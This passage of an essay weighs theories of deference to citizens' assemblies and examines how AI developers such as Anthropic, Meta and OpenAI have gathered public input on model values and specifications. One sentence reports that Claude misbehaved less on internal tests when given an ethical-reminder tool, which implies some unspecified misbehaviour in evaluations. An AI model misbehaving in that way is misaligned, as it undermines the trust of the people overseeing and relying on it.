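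Lafont answers that if unconsidered opinion deserves no special hearing, it is hard to see why anyone should hold elections, where people can vote without deliberating. "Democracies are stuck with the people they have," she writes. Her objection is not decisive, because elections also let voters remove a bad government, which they can do without much study.

A better reason to limit hypothetical consent is that it counts for less when people have actually refused. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would have agreed, but not on a patient who is awake and refuses, even if the surgeon is sure that an hour's reading would change the patient's mind. Similarly, a deliberative poll is useful evidence when nobody has asked the public, but a much weaker reason for overruling people who have been asked and have said no.

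Fishkin's other answer is to let far more people deliberate. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which voters would meet near their homes to discuss the issues. If nearly everyone went, few people would have to defer to the conclusions of a discussion they had missed. Lafont likes the idea, and the two disagree mainly about what to do until it is practical. Fishkin regards deliberative polls as the second-best option. Lafont says she would accept a second-best option that led towards the same goal, but she says that getting most people to defer to the few who deliberated leads away from it.

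This last claim is partly a prediction about how assemblies affect public debate, and there is little evidence for it. In *Participatory Deliberative Democracy in Complex Mass Societies*, Warren (2020) knows of no evidence that assemblies crowd out public debate, and says the little existing research suggests that they draw attention to an issue. Many assemblies probably do neither, since so few people hear of them.

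### Can outsiders judge for themselves when to defer?

Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, argues that Lafont overlooks the many ways people sensibly rely on others. A passenger on a sinking ship obeys the captain because she judges that somebody must coordinate the escape, and a patient follows her doctor's advice because she judges that the doctor knows more. Both use their own judgement to decide when to defer and how far.

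Goodin suggests that someone outside a deliberative poll look at how opinions changed among participants who began with her view, and not just at what the majority concluded. His example is a poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many participants arrived preferring a directly elected president to one chosen by two thirds of Parliament, which they saw as a "politician's republic". A very large proportion of them switched after hearing that only the parties could afford a national campaign, which made a party politician more likely to win a direct election. Goodin thinks a viewer who had shared their initial opinion could reasonably change her mind too after seeing the television report on the poll.

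We can sometimes use the final vote alone to learn a good deal about how opponents moved. Suppose an assembly of 100 mirrors the public at the start, with 60 members against a proposal and 40 in favour. The table gives the smallest number of opponents who must have changed sides.

| Final vote for the proposal | Opponents who switched, at least |
|---|---|
| 52 of 100 | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| 65 of 100 | 25 of 60 (42%) |
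| 80 of 100 | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| 90 of 100 | 50 of 60 (83%) |

If an assembly votes 90 to 10 for a proposal, an outsider who opposes it and knows nothing else about herself should expect that she would probably have changed her mind had she taken part. This is a serious problem for Lafont's claim that outsiders can't tell how their views would have changed. The majority can't resemble everyone, but an individual can still estimate which side she would have joined. By Lafont's own definition, deference isn't blind if she has even a weak reason to expect that she would have agreed with the majority.

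However, outsiders know other things about themselves, such as their religion. Suppose ten of the 60 opponents belong to a strict religious group, and nine of those ten stay opposed. An outsider from the same group should then estimate her chance of switching as closer to one in ten than to five in six. Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, and she would need to know how assembly members who share her values voted. The calculation also assumes that people who accept an invitation are as open to persuasion as people who refuse it, which nobody has shown. Goodin's method is therefore most useful for questions that depend little on people's deepest values.

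Lafont replies to Goodin that using your own judgement to choose whom to follow is not enough for democracy. Citizens could freely hand every decision to a dictator they could later dismiss, and they would still not be living in a democracy. Goodin can accept this, because he also wants people to check that those they follow share their values.

Goodin and Lafont's real disagreement is about a citizen who follows the majority because she thinks majorities usually find the correct answer. Goodin compares her to a patient who trusts her cancer specialist. Lafont says that she can obey the majority's decision but can't make it her own. If she accepts on trust that doctors should be allowed to edit the genes of human embryos, she doesn't know whether this is because the technique is harmless or because the benefits outweigh the risks, so she can't tell what to believe about other treatments.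 This explains well why a verdict without reasons is of so little use, but it is a weaker objection to an assembly that publishes its reasons.

Lafont does accept one of Goodin's arguments for following a majority. The argument rests on a proof by Rae and Taylor that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person what she wants more often than any other rule. For example, three voters might each be equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of one another. Under majority rule, a voter loses only if both of the others disagree with her, so she gets her way 3/4 of the time. If every change needed all three votes, she would get her way whenever she opposed a change but only 1/4 of the time when she wanted one, or 5/8 of the time overall (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4).

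Lafont agrees that people who follow majorities for this reason are not deferring blindly, because they expect decisions that match their values. But citizens could have a similar reason to follow representative assemblies over many questions, since they would probably have ended up in the majority on most of them. The reasoning fails for people whose views are almost always in the minority, because their chances of being in the majority are not independent from one question to the next. These people have the most to fear from assemblies, and from majority rule in general.

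The political scientists André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg propose a compromise called semi-blind deference, in which how much an outsider should find out depends on her own opinion and the size of the assembly's majority. If a large majority confirms what she already thought, she can go along with it. If it contradicts her, or if she is torn, she should look at the assembly's arguments and at other sources. If the assembly split 52 to 48, she should look closely at these whatever she thinks. Lafont finds all of this plausible but says that none of it is blind deference as she defines it, since the outsider is either following her own opinion or forming one. This leaves open whether people who have no opinion and don't intend to form one should defer.

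### Trust as a guide for the inattentive

MacKenzie and Warren had such people in mind when they proposed in 2012 that voters could use an assembly's recommendation as a trusted guide. Warren and Gastil develop the idea, arguing that nobody can study every public question, so people have to choose which ones to study and whom to trust on the rest. Trusting someone means judging that they are competent and have your interests in view, and that judgement can be good or bad. Licences help people judge doctors, and rules on conflicts of interest help them judge courts, but voters facing a contested political question have almost no such help. If they could rely on an assembly for some questions, they would have more time to study the ones on which they trust nobody.

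Instead of deferring to the assembly, these voters would probably rely on a party's advice, a headline or a guess, and parties have a stake in electoral reform. Lafont objects that people who vote on trust distort the result. She imagines a proposal that wins 80% instead of 65% because voters with no view of their own backed it, which makes its opponents look far more isolated than they are.

The size of this effect depends on what the trusting voters would otherwise have done. If they would have stayed at home, they must make up about 43% of all voters to raise support from 65% to 80%. If they would have voted no, 15% is enough. Because so few people know about assemblies, 43% seems out of reach for most of them, but 15% is possible.

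Much of this dispute would disappear if voters relied on an assembly for the facts but drew their own conclusions. Lafont accepts that members are ordinary people who are unlikely to have hidden agendas, so voters have good reason to believe what they report. An Oregon voter who learned from the panel that a sentencing measure would apply to 15-year-olds had to trust the panel's honesty, but she did not need to share its views on punishment. This approach still requires voters to read a page, and some never will.

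Trust of either kind has conditions. Ballangé (2024), in *Should Citizens Trust their Randomly Selected Peers?*, argues that advocates have underestimated these conditions and risk a backlash. Ballangé (2025), in *The Trust-Building Use of Minipublics in Times of Democratic Crisis*, adds that assemblies depend on people's confidence in the wider system that authorises them and responds to them. If so, assemblies can't easily restore trust where it is missing. The Irish basic-income experiment gives some reason for hope, because the gains came from people with little trust in politicians. But everyone in that experiment read a neutral account of the assembly's work. In real life, people who distrust the government may also distrust its account of the assembly.

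### Should an assembly's decision ever be binding?

Defenders of binding power say that Lafont exaggerates how much members differ from everyone else. Members learn about one subject, then go back to their ordinary lives and live under the rules they made. Everyone had a chance of being selected. Members can explain their decisions in public, as officials do, and they owe nothing to donors or parties. Elected politicians also decide for people who have not deliberated, and often for people who voted against them.

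Lafont, in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, concedes that a system in which many groups drawn by lot took turns to decide could be fully equal, because no class of people would dominate any other. But she thinks citizens would be alienated from even very good decisions if they had no way to tell whether they could endorse the reasons behind them. People who govern themselves need some control over what the law says, as well as an equal chance of writing it.

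Lafont's critics reply that her own position has the same weakness, because she defends the power of constitutional courts, whose judges are much less like the public than an assembly is. Goodin points out that she also settles for less than full agreement, since she asks only that people find a law reasonable enough not to oppose it actively. Lafont answers that any citizen can go to court and force the majority to justify a law. Even those who lose receive specific reasons, which they can use to reopen the question later. That is an advantage over a secret ballot, after which the losers learn only the vote count. But an assembly that explained its decision would share this advantage, and a government could also let citizens petition to force a referendum on the decision.

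With a safeguard like that, the two sides would not disagree by much, because Lafont would consider giving assemblies some decision-making power, such as sharing the work of a court or screening citizens' proposals before parliament takes them up. Few assemblies have binding power, but Warren mentions Wenling in China, where officials have given real power to a process that includes deliberative polls. The alternative there is authoritarian rule, so it would be odd to object that the process falls short of full participation.

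### A vote of 90 to 10 inside and 40 to 60 outside

Much of the disagreement can remain even after the public reads an assembly's reasons. In a hypothetical case, an AI developer asks an assembly whether its chatbot should alert a parent when a teenager mentions self-harm, and the members vote 90 to 10 in favor. The company publishes their evidence and arguments, the public reads them, and 60% of people still vote against the rule.

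Lafont's argument implies that the company may not impose the rule just because the assembly voted for it. Supporters can cite the assembly's vote when they ask opponents to reconsider, and opponents should answer the members' arguments. Lafont need not say that the 60% are right or that their vote ends the matter. She thinks a majority alone cannot settle a question of fundamental rights, and a teenager's privacy and safety might both count as such rights.

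Fishkin has to say whether these voters have deliberated. He can maintain that the assembly is still the better guide to considered opinion if they only read a report. But if they spent a day discussing it in good conditions, then the public's considered opinion is 60 to 40 against, and the assembly predicted it badly. Explaining every defeat by saying that voters had not thought hard enough would make the claim about what they "would think" impossible to test. Anyone who relies on that claim should say before the vote how much reading or discussion would be enough to count as deliberation.

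Goodin has to side with the voters, because he says that nobody can demand deference from people who do not themselves find the arguments for it compelling. An opponent of the assembly's recommendation still has good reason to ask why so many assembly members who first agreed with her changed their minds. She might learn a fact she had missed, or find that they were persuaded by a speaker she has reason to distrust.

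The opponents did examine the arguments, as Bächtiger and Goldberg would have asked. MacKenzie and Warren meant their guide for people who weren't following the issue, so it gives an informed opponent no reason to defer. Voters who trusted the assembly may even have made the opposition look weaker than it was. Of every 100 voters, 60 voted against the rule and 40 voted for it. If a quarter of those 40 were simply trusting the assembly, then 60 of the remaining 90 voters, or two thirds, were against the rule.

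Only someone who thinks an assembly's decisions should be binding could want the rule to take effect, and the rule would then override an informed majority. This can be justified if the majority is threatening somebody's rights, which is also how people usually defend the power of courts. Otherwise, a defender of binding assemblies has to claim that the members judged better than the majority, and then it is hard to explain why the company did not ask child psychologists instead.

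Evidence could settle several of these disagreements. The company could repeat the exercise with a new assembly, different organisers and different speakers. If the second vote were 55 to 45, the first would be weak evidence of what the public would think after deliberating. The company could also invite a random sample of the 60% to go through the same process, paying them enough that few refused. If most of them changed sides and still held their new opinion a year later, Fishkin would be right about what these voters would think. If few did, Lafont would be right that people outside the assembly can't assume they would have followed its majority. Interviews could show how many opponents doubted a factual claim, such as that teenagers would stop confiding in the chatbot, and how many accepted the facts but cared more about privacy.

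Suppose the results all favoured the assembly, so that most opponents would accept the rule if they deliberated. They still would not have actually accepted it. Fishkin could treat the results as a strong reason to adopt the rule, and Lafont as a strong reason to let more people deliberate and then vote again. No further experiment could settle this, because they disagree about how much weight to give people's predicted approval when those people have actually said no. Lafont has the better case when a second vote is affordable and the decision can wait. If the decision is urgent and nobody has been able to ask the public, predicted approval is better than nothing.

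## How have AI companies used public input to set model values?

No AI company is known to have held an assembly, published the assembly's reasons and then let the public vote. Since 2023, companies have run simpler public-input processes, in which they collect views on model behaviour from people outside the company. In some, participants discussed the subject with one another, while in others they individually voted on short statements or ranked a chatbot's answers.

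| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | Who turned their views into text | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Wrote statements and voted on them | Researchers | An experimental model, and one principle for Claude |
| Community Forum on Generative AI (Meta and Stanford, 2023) | 1,545 people | Deliberated online | Nobody; the result was a set of survey answers | Advice to Meta |
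| Collective alignment (OpenAI, 2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked chatbot answers | OpenAI staff and AI models | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Industry-Wide Forum (Stanford and six companies, 2026) | 503 people in the United States and India | Deliberated | Nobody; the result was a set of survey answers | Advice to the companies |
| CoVal (OpenAI, 2026) | The same people as in 2025, plus 297 new ones for a test | Wrote and rated criteria for good answers | AI models, with human review | A public dataset |

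### A constitution built from votes

Anthropic ran its 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The participants were roughly representative of American adults by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website that shows people short statements and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. They could add statements for others to vote on but could not reply to one another, so they did not deliberate as members of an assembly do. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes (Anthropic, 2023). The average participant cast 34 votes, and so voted on only about 3% of the statements.

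Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and here it found two, which agreed on most statements. The researchers looked for statements that both groups supported. Polis can measure this by multiplying the share who agree in one group by the share who agree in the other. If 90% of each group agrees, the score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If 98% of a large group and 45% of a small group agree, the score is only 0.44, even when the large group contains four fifths of the participants and overall support is 87%.

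This kind of scoring stops a large group from outvoting a small one. But it also excludes the statements that divide people most, which are the ones where it matters whose values a model follows. The researchers produced 75 principles, and about half of the ideas in them overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in nine social categories, such as age, religion and disability. It also tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other model refused.

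The public's text changed the model's behaviour without making it less capable. The model's lower bias is not evidence of public support, though, because principles that stress impartiality would probably reduce bias whoever wrote them. Anthropic adopted little of the text for its products. According to its model card for Claude 3 (2024), one principle came from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people. Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3's constitution, a list of separate principles, with a long text that explains the reasons behind it.

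### Deliberation that produced no rules

Meta came closer to a citizens' assembly by working with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a policy research company, to hold deliberative polls. The forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the laboratory.

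Democracy Technologies reports that participants attended two online sessions, one on the principles that should guide chatbots when they offer advice and the other on how chatbots should interact with people and help them interact with others. Kris Rose, a Meta official, told the site that he knew of no other company that had used this approach. According to Tech Policy Press, a recurring theme in two such forums was that people were open to many uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed.

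A developer can't train a model directly on that result. The company first has to write rules that define "properly informed", which could mean a notice when users sign up, a label on every conversation or a warning before the model does something unusual. Nobody checks those rules with the people who deliberated. Two companies could both follow the forum's advice and build models that behave quite differently.

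Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* warns that competition and profit may lead large technology companies to overlook ethical problems that ordinary people would notice. This is a good argument for holding such forums. But if that is the danger, it remains when the same companies decide what to do with the forums' answers.

The later Industry-Wide Forum dealt with AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Its first members were Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal (Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*). DoorDash and Microsoft joined afterwards (*DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the six. The forum's 503 participants considered high-stakes decisions, privacy and cultural questions (*Stanford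 Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents*, 2026). The Collective Intelligence Project, which advised the forum, writes in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that the choices include how much leeway an agent should have and how to trade convenience and speed against privacy and oversight.

A joint forum has an advantage over one run by a single company, because no member can easily shape the questions around its own product. But it is less clear who should act on the answers, since each of the six companies can wait for the others to act.

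In its early announcement of the forum, the laboratory promised to gather public feedback. *People Shaping AI*, a later announcement, described the forum as putting everyday people "at the center of decisions about AI agents". The first description is more accurate, because participants gave considered opinions but the companies still made the decisions.

### Ranking answers instead of reading the rules

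OpenAI tried several formats before its main study. A speech published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government office for digital participation, describes an assembly held with OpenAI in which people weighed competing values such as honesty and harmlessness. A survey of 1,000 Americans also set the agenda for an online deliberative forum. In February 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It wanted to consider much broader public input in future.

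In the study it published that August, OpenAI showed each participant 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people reasonably disagree, each with four possible answers. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) compared participants' rankings with those of the Model Spec Ranker, an AI model instructed to rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time.

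The 80% figure measures agreement on how to rank answers, which is narrower than public support. If it counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's later work did, two people ranking at random would agree 50% of the time. Four answers make six pairs, so 80% would mean a participant and the ranker typically put about five of the six pairs in the same order. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where many people would expect a public debate.

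The ranker's earlier training is another problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings may have matched participants' partly because it had already learned what people tend to like, regardless of what the Spec contained. The study would be more convincing if OpenAI had also reported how often the same model's rankings matched people's without the Spec.

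The participants were not representative of the world's population either. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people, and everyone had to be able to read English. OpenAI calls the group small and admits that its entry criteria introduced selection bias.

### From disagreements to new rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the cases where participants and the ranker differed, suggested a change, and checked whether the ranker then agreed with participants more often. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported each one. The researcher could pick up things the automated method missed. For example, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to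 notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation.

The automated method costs less and could handle far more people, but it relies on the ranker both to find the disagreement and to test the remedy. If the ranker misinterprets the Spec, the method will change the text to fix a problem that isn't there.

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits. They adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, which it lists among the study's limitations.

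Under the rules of the review, OpenAI was less willing to adopt a change the higher it stood in the Spec's order of authority. OpenAI explains in its account of the Spec that the hard rules at the top apply to everyone, while users and developers can override many of the defaults below. The public therefore had the most influence over behaviour that users can often change themselves, and the least over limits they cannot change. One reason for this is that a mistake in a rule against helping to build weapons could be catastrophic. But people who dislike a hard rule cannot override it, so they have the strongest claim to a say in it.

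OpenAI's main reason for declining some proposals is that participants judged one answer at a time and could not see risks that appear only at scale. This is a fair point. Someone may want a chatbot to help her write a persuasive leaflet but object to a campaign sending individually tailored messages to a million voters, and a rule that allows the first may also allow the second. However, OpenAI did not present this argument to participants or ask them to weigh trade-offs. Members of an assembly would have heard the argument from an expert or an opponent before they voted. OpenAI concedes that its method needs more context and more time for deliberation.

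### What the CoVal data add

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published the criteria that participants had written and rated during the same study. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) wanted to record why people prefer one answer to another, which rankings alone can't show. Participants scored each criterion from –10, for something the model should strongly avoid, to 10, for something it should certainly do. After AI models removed unclear or irrelevant criteria, about 15,000 remained for 986 prompts.

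The researchers released a full version, which keeps criteria that contradict each other, and a core version, which has up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal, the full version has one positively rated criterion against adding religious commentary unless the user asks for it and another in favour of including relevant Islamic context. The core version leaves both out. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views of the people surveyed.

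Many of the full version's criteria also had very little support. Participants did not see what others had written, so each new criterion had only its author's rating. In an assembly, other members would have questioned a proposal like that, and its author might have improved or dropped it.

CoVal also came closest of these exercises to testing its results on outsiders. Hitzig and colleagues recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 newcomers from 31 countries to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts, then checked whether the criteria predicted the rankings. For any two answers, people preferred the one that scored better on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the result was similar for newcomers. The criteria predicted the crowd's average ranking better, matching it on about three quarters of the pairs.

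The two results are compatible because individual differences cancel out in an average. A model that takes its values from a crowd could therefore follow the average closely and still often give an individual the answer she liked less. The newcomers only ranked chatbot answers, and nobody asked them whether they would accept the criteria as rules or whether a company should collect rules this way.

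OpenAI has not adopted the criteria as policy. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants, not the company, and recommend the data mainly for research and diagnosis. The several GPT-5 models they scored generally met about two of the four core criteria. Failing to meet a criterion is not necessarily a fault, because some criteria conflict with other principles, such as safety or intellectual freedom.

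### Who wrote the texts now in use?

Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic led the writing of the constitution the company published in January 2026. Anthropic also lists Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, as well as plans to consult more experts in fields such as law, theology and psychology, but it mentions no survey, vote or assembly. The public appears to have had a smaller part in this text than in the 2023 experiment.

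The form of the text may be one reason. In 2023, researchers could add a popular statement directly to a list of principles. Anthropic now thinks that models need to understand the reasons for what it asks of them, and a statement that people approved with a click does not include reasons. The company also wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read and prioritized precision over accessibility, which makes the text harder for outsiders to judge, even though anyone may read and reuse it.

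Anthropic has since held discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, as described in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. It hopes these discussions might inform the constitution. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as an external conscience, led to an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a tool that returned a brief reminder of its ethical commitments while it worked on a task. Claude misbehaved much less on several internal tests, though the researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause to use the tool. Outside advice had an effect here, but it came from people with special knowledge of moral traditions rather than a representative sample of the public.

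In March 2026 Anthropic also published a study of what its users hope for and fear from AI. The study had 81,000 participants in 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the team that publishes this kind of research uses its findings to inform changes to Claude's behaviour. Despite its size, the sample was self-selected. Participants already used Claude and chose to answer, so the study left out everyone who avoids AI or objects to it. Anthropic also asked them about their lives and wishes, which is useful for designing a product, but did not ask them to settle conflicts between rules.

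Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the company's Model Spec, and staff from research, product, legal, communications and other departments comment on it. OpenAI attributes many changes since the first version to feedback forms, public criticism and its efforts to gather democratic input. However, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, for the October 2026 version, OpenAI says it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers and users direct the models within those boundaries.

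The new version also makes it hard to trace what became of the public's earlier suggestions. OpenAI changed the Spec after its 2025 study, but has since reorganised the whole document and dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. When OpenAI published the update, it explained that it now wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The more a model relies on judgement, the less anyone can predict its behaviour from public rankings on particular prompts.

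*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance the new Spec strikes. An open invitation costs little and can reveal errors that the staff missed. But it attracts people with the time and interest to reply, as did the call that drew 1,603 submissions in British Columbia, and they can respond only after the company has published the text.

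Other developers are now publishing such documents too, including Microsoft, which released its own in September 2026. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world have begun to write them, although little independent guidance exists. For now, each company decides how much the public should contribute.

### Is it consultation or display?

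Critics object that the company keeps control at every stage. It selects the participants and the questions, interprets the answers and decides which to use. The exercises above give some support to all three complaints. OpenAI chose the prompts in advance. Meta's forum considered how chatbots should give advice, which assumes that they should. OpenAI's staff and models, not the participants, wrote the proposals that came out of the 2025 study, and the company could reject any of them in its review.

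A 2026 study of the European Union's citizens' panels on technology argues that consultation can be for show. An institution that consults people gains a reputation for listening, whether or not their views change anything. The risk is probably greater for a company than for a government, because voters can remove a government that ignores them. Böker's objection to assemblies in general also applies here: an event designed by people in authority rarely lets citizens challenge that authority. None of the five exercises asked participants whether the company should be the one to decide.

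Other people's retellings can also make public input look more substantial than it was, without anyone intending it. In the project run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, participants voted on separate statements, and most of them never saw most of the statements. Tech Policy Press writes that the two organizations gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution, which would lead a reader to picture something like Iceland's Constitutional Council.

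The companies give reasons for keeping control, and some are good. They are legally and practically responsible for what their models do, and they know about risks that a member of the public judging a single answer would miss. OpenAI argues that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and it wants the public to help shape its models' defaults because those defaults are powerful. Anthropic does not want Claude to follow any one tradition's worldview and hopes that outsiders will form a community that criticises texts like its constitution. A company waiting for a perfect process would still have to train its models on some set of values in the meantime.

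OpenAI has also been fairly open about the weaknesses of its study. It published the data so that other researchers can check its interpretation, and reported that it had declined some proposals. It also lists legitimacy as a concern, because people may find it hard to follow an update process with many automated parts. These disclosures suggest that OpenAI was not only trying to look good.

The charge that these exercises were only for show therefore seems too strong for Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's 2025 study, since both led to identifiable changes. It is harder to dismiss for the deliberative forums, whose advice was so general that a company could claim to be following it already. Yet the forums were the only exercises in which people deliberated, so the participants with the most considered opinions had the least traceable effect on any text.

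No developer is known to have asked a new sample of the public whether it would accept a finished constitution, including the parts it disliked. Most people have probably never heard of these exercises, so the lack of protest is not evidence of consent. If more people knew about them, some might react like the participants in the Belgian experiment on transport spending, who on average rated partial adoption below no consultation at all. OpenAI also adopted only some proposals, although it gave reasons for declining the others.

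## What would justify a claim that the public backs an AI's values?

A developer that says the public backs its model's values is describing the views of people who have mostly never read the model's constitution. Referendums provide good evidence of how such claims fail. But an AI constitution differs from a new voting system in several ways, some of which affect the evidence a developer would need to support its claim.

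### Where the comparison with referendums breaks down

Most of a chatbot's users, like most of Ontario's voters, have never heard of the small group working on a text that will affect them. An AI constitution also covers many subjects in one document, so it could suffer from the bundling problem that probably hurt Chile's first draft.

The biggest difference is that AI developers don't put their rules to a public vote. Ontario's government learned in one evening that 63% of voters did not want the assembly's plan. A developer has no such figure for how many users dislike a rule. Some of those users complain or leave, but others stay because the product is useful or because their employer chose it. People who avoid AI altogether don't appear in the company's data. Facebook once let users vote on some of its platform policies, but the experiment failed, which Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social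 License for Transformative AI*, attributes to low turnout. A developer that invited all its users to vote on a constitution might well have the same problem.

The affected public is also worldwide. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than a billion monthly users by June. These users share no electoral roll or government.

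A company adopts the text that sets an AI's values. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes transparency from democratic authorisation. Anyone can read the constitution Anthropic published, but the people it affects can't hold the company to account for it. British Columbia's government also kept a lot of control over its referendums, including the threshold and the wording, but voters could have removed that government at the next election.

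It is less important that everyone agree on a chatbot's defaults than on a voting system, because users who dislike the defaults can switch to a competitor or tell the model to behave differently. A British Columbian who disliked the single transferable vote could not have kept the old system for herself. But these options don't help with rules that users can't change, or help people affected by a model that somebody else uses, such as job applicants whose applications an employer screens with AI.

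Finally, election officials can carry out a new voting system exactly as written, but a model may not follow the principles in its constitution. The constitution also may not cover all of a company's models. Abiri points out that Anthropic's constitution applies to its mainline, general-access models, and that the company told *TIME* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same text. Public support for a constitution is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the public supports what the company's models do.

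### Four claims a developer might make

"The public backs our model's values" could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| We consulted people | A record of who took part, what they said and what the company changed | Nobody can trace any decision to what they said |
| A representative group endorsed this | The group's vote on the final text, and data on how its members were chosen | Members saw only an early draft, or most arrived as supporters |
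| The public would endorse it on reflection | Similar verdicts from several groups with different organisers and speakers | Verdicts that depend on the organisers, or that members abandon within months |
| The public accepts it | Approval, or willingness to live with the text, among people who had no part in it | Many opponents who also deny that the company may decide |

Companies can already make the first claim, and it has some value because consultation can reveal problems that staff have missed. In *Living constitutions*, a proposal for national AI models, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale of participation. It runs from events staged to justify a decision already made, through consultation that binds nobody, to real power for citizens. They don't insist that a process reach the top of the scale, but they want its designers to state where it falls.

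None of the company exercises described earlier would support the second claim, because participants never voted on a finished constitution. A developer could easily fix this by sending the final text back to participants for a vote. It should also publish how many members merely found the text tolerable, since a large majority in favor can include many of them.

The third claim is a prediction about people who have not deliberated. One assembly is weak evidence for it, since the assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario made different choices. A developer would need to hold more assemblies and include people who normally refuse invitations to take part.

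The fourth claim doesn't follow from the other three. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) might disagree, because in *From Clicks to Consensus* they propose "consent assemblies", in which a randomly selected panel decides whether to consent to a use of data on behalf of everyone affected. One of their two scenarios is training generative AI. Their case against individual consent is strong. Few people read the notices they click on, and one person's data often reveals something about others who were never asked. A panel could study the question properly and attach conditions to its consent.

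A panel like this may well make better decisions about data than millions of people clicking carelessly. But it provides only the endorsement of a representative group. If 50 strangers consent, someone who objects still has not, and a company that reports that "the public consented" hides her objection. The same would be true if a panel approved a model's values.

### A test of acceptance

In the experiments on persuasion and acceptance, researchers used most of the methods that a test of the fourth claim would need. Such a test could have five steps:

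1. An independent research group draws a fresh random sample and pays people enough that few refuse.
2. Participants read the constitution, along with answers that a model trained on it gave to difficult questions.
3. The researchers tell a random third of them that the company wrote the text, a third that outside experts did, and a third that a citizens' assembly did.
4. Participants vote on separate clauses and on the whole text. Anyone who objects is asked whether they could live with it anyway, and whether the company has the right to decide.
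5. The researchers compare the result with a pass mark that they published in advance.

Reading a text as long as Anthropic's takes about 80 minutes at 250 words a minute, so many participants would need a summary. Critics of the text, as well as its authors, should check that the summary is fair. Someone outside the company should also choose the questions for the model and take its first answer to each. Otherwise, the company could show only the model's best answers.

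General principles are easy to approve. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* describes 1,000 simulated discussions in which AI agents representing invented people drafted policies on AI safety. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. They showed real disagreement only when the researchers made them divide a fixed budget between competing priorities. Real people may agree less readily than simulated ones, but most would probably still approve of a model that is "honest and caring". People asked to judge a model's values should therefore see cases where two principles conflict and the model had to choose.

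Only the group that is told the truth about who wrote the text should count towards the pass mark. If approval is 50% when people think the company wrote it and 65% when they think an assembly did, a company that wrote the text itself can claim only 50% approval. The other groups' answers show how much the supposed author affects approval. The researchers would have to correct the false descriptions afterwards. If staff, experts and an assembly had all contributed to the text, the researchers could avoid false descriptions by varying which contribution they mention.

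A sample of 1,000 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a result near 50%, but the margin grows quickly when researchers divide the sample into subgroups.

| Group within a sample of 1,000 | People | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| People given one of the three authors | 333 | 5.4 points |
| People who vote on a given clause, if each person votes on 10 of 50 | 200 | 6.9 points |
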